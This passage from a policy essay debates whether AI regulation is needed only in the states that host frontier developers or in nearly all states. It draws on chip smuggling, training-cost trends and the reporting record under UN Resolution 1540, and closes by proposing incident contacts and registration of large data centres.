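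The third premise looks weakest at present. The White House relies on a voluntary accord and opposes US state AI laws it considers onerous, but a law in Kenya can't fill the gap this leaves. Supporters of the few-state view can reasonably reply that campaigners would do better to press for a stronger US federal law than for fifty laws in other countries.

The opposing view is that nearly every state needs rules, because data centres, misuse and eventually developers will spread. Malaysia's apparent role in chip smuggling shows how a country without a frontier developer can weaken controls that others depend on. Gupta and Reddie add that dangerous systems need not be large. Ukraine's army, for example, uses models with only millions of parameters, on small computers about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. They also argue that controls on computing power overlook the surveillance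 and biometric exclusion that people in the Global South already face from imported AI systems.

This evidence supports wider regulation, but not copies of the EU's systemic-risk tier. Even if every country adopted a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, it would not cover a targeting system that runs on a small drone. Laws on weapons, policing and hacking would be more useful.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger lies in the newest models or in any model above a fixed level of capability. Suppose the first model that can seriously help with a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost of training an equally capable one halves every year. After five years it would cost about $31 million, which hundreds of companies in dozens of countries could afford. The most advanced models would still come from a few developers, but many others could build a dangerous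 one. On these assumptions the few-state view is right for a while, and the delay is useful mainly if governments use it to build defences.

Belfield's own proposals fall between the two views. He starts with domestic rules in the developer states, then adds an international agency to check them and an agreement under which countries without a certified system of frontier regulation could not import advanced chips. The agreement would give adopting states the incentive they now lack. But a country that wanted chips for its hospitals and universities would also have to build a regulator for training runs that nobody plans to carry out there.

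### What happened when every state had to legislate

Governments have tried something similar with weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Most states have no such weapons and little of the relevant industry. Supporters thought these states should legislate anyway, because smugglers could use any country with weak controls.

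According to the United Nations, 185 of its 193 member states had sent the Security Council's committee a first report by August 2025. The committee had received 539 reports in all, or about three per reporting state over two decades. Only two states sent additional information in the latest reporting period.

UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, says that 157 states had named a national contact point for Resolution 1540. The United Nations has recorded 48 states with national plans for carrying out the resolution, about a quarter of its members, and 33 requests for help from 24 states. Six of ASEAN's eleven members have export control laws, which are relevant in Southeast Asia because of its ports and electronics factories.

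The duty also applies to states with little to regulate, such as Costa Rica, which has no army. In April 2026, 22 years after the resolution, Costa Rica was still preparing its national plan. Germany paid for a two-day workshop on the plan, attended by more than 40 people from nearly twenty ministries and institutions. The work may well improve customs and chemical safety, but a small government has little staff time for it.

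The committee is short of people too. It had no chair for the year when it was due to brief the Security Council in March 2026, so the United States gave the briefing. Members called for the UN to fill vacancies in the committee's group of experts, and several mentioned uneven capacity and poor access to technical help in developing countries. The next full review of the resolution is due in 2027.

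These figures show that a duty on all states can get 96 percent of them to report, though far fewer make a plan. They don't measure whether terrorists found it harder to get weapons. Unlike the anti-money-laundering lists, the resolution has no regular penalty to push slow governments to do more. But it has created a network of officials who know whom to contact. In February 2026, India trained customs and other officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, in controlling sensitive trade.

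A universal duty on AI would need the support of the United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council. It would also fit most states less well than Resolution 1540 does, because dangerous chemicals pass through ports almost everywhere, while frontier training happens in very few places. Requiring every state to have an AI regulator would probably produce many reports and few inspections.

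A narrower duty could depend on which data centres a state hosts. Every government might have to name a contact for serious incidents and help trace smuggled chips, which existing customs and cyber emergency staff could do. Only a state that allowed a data centre above a certain size would have to register it, learn who was renting it for large training runs, and let inspectors in. Costa Rica could meet its duties with a few officials, while the United Arab Emirates would need a proper inspectorate before its new data centres opened.
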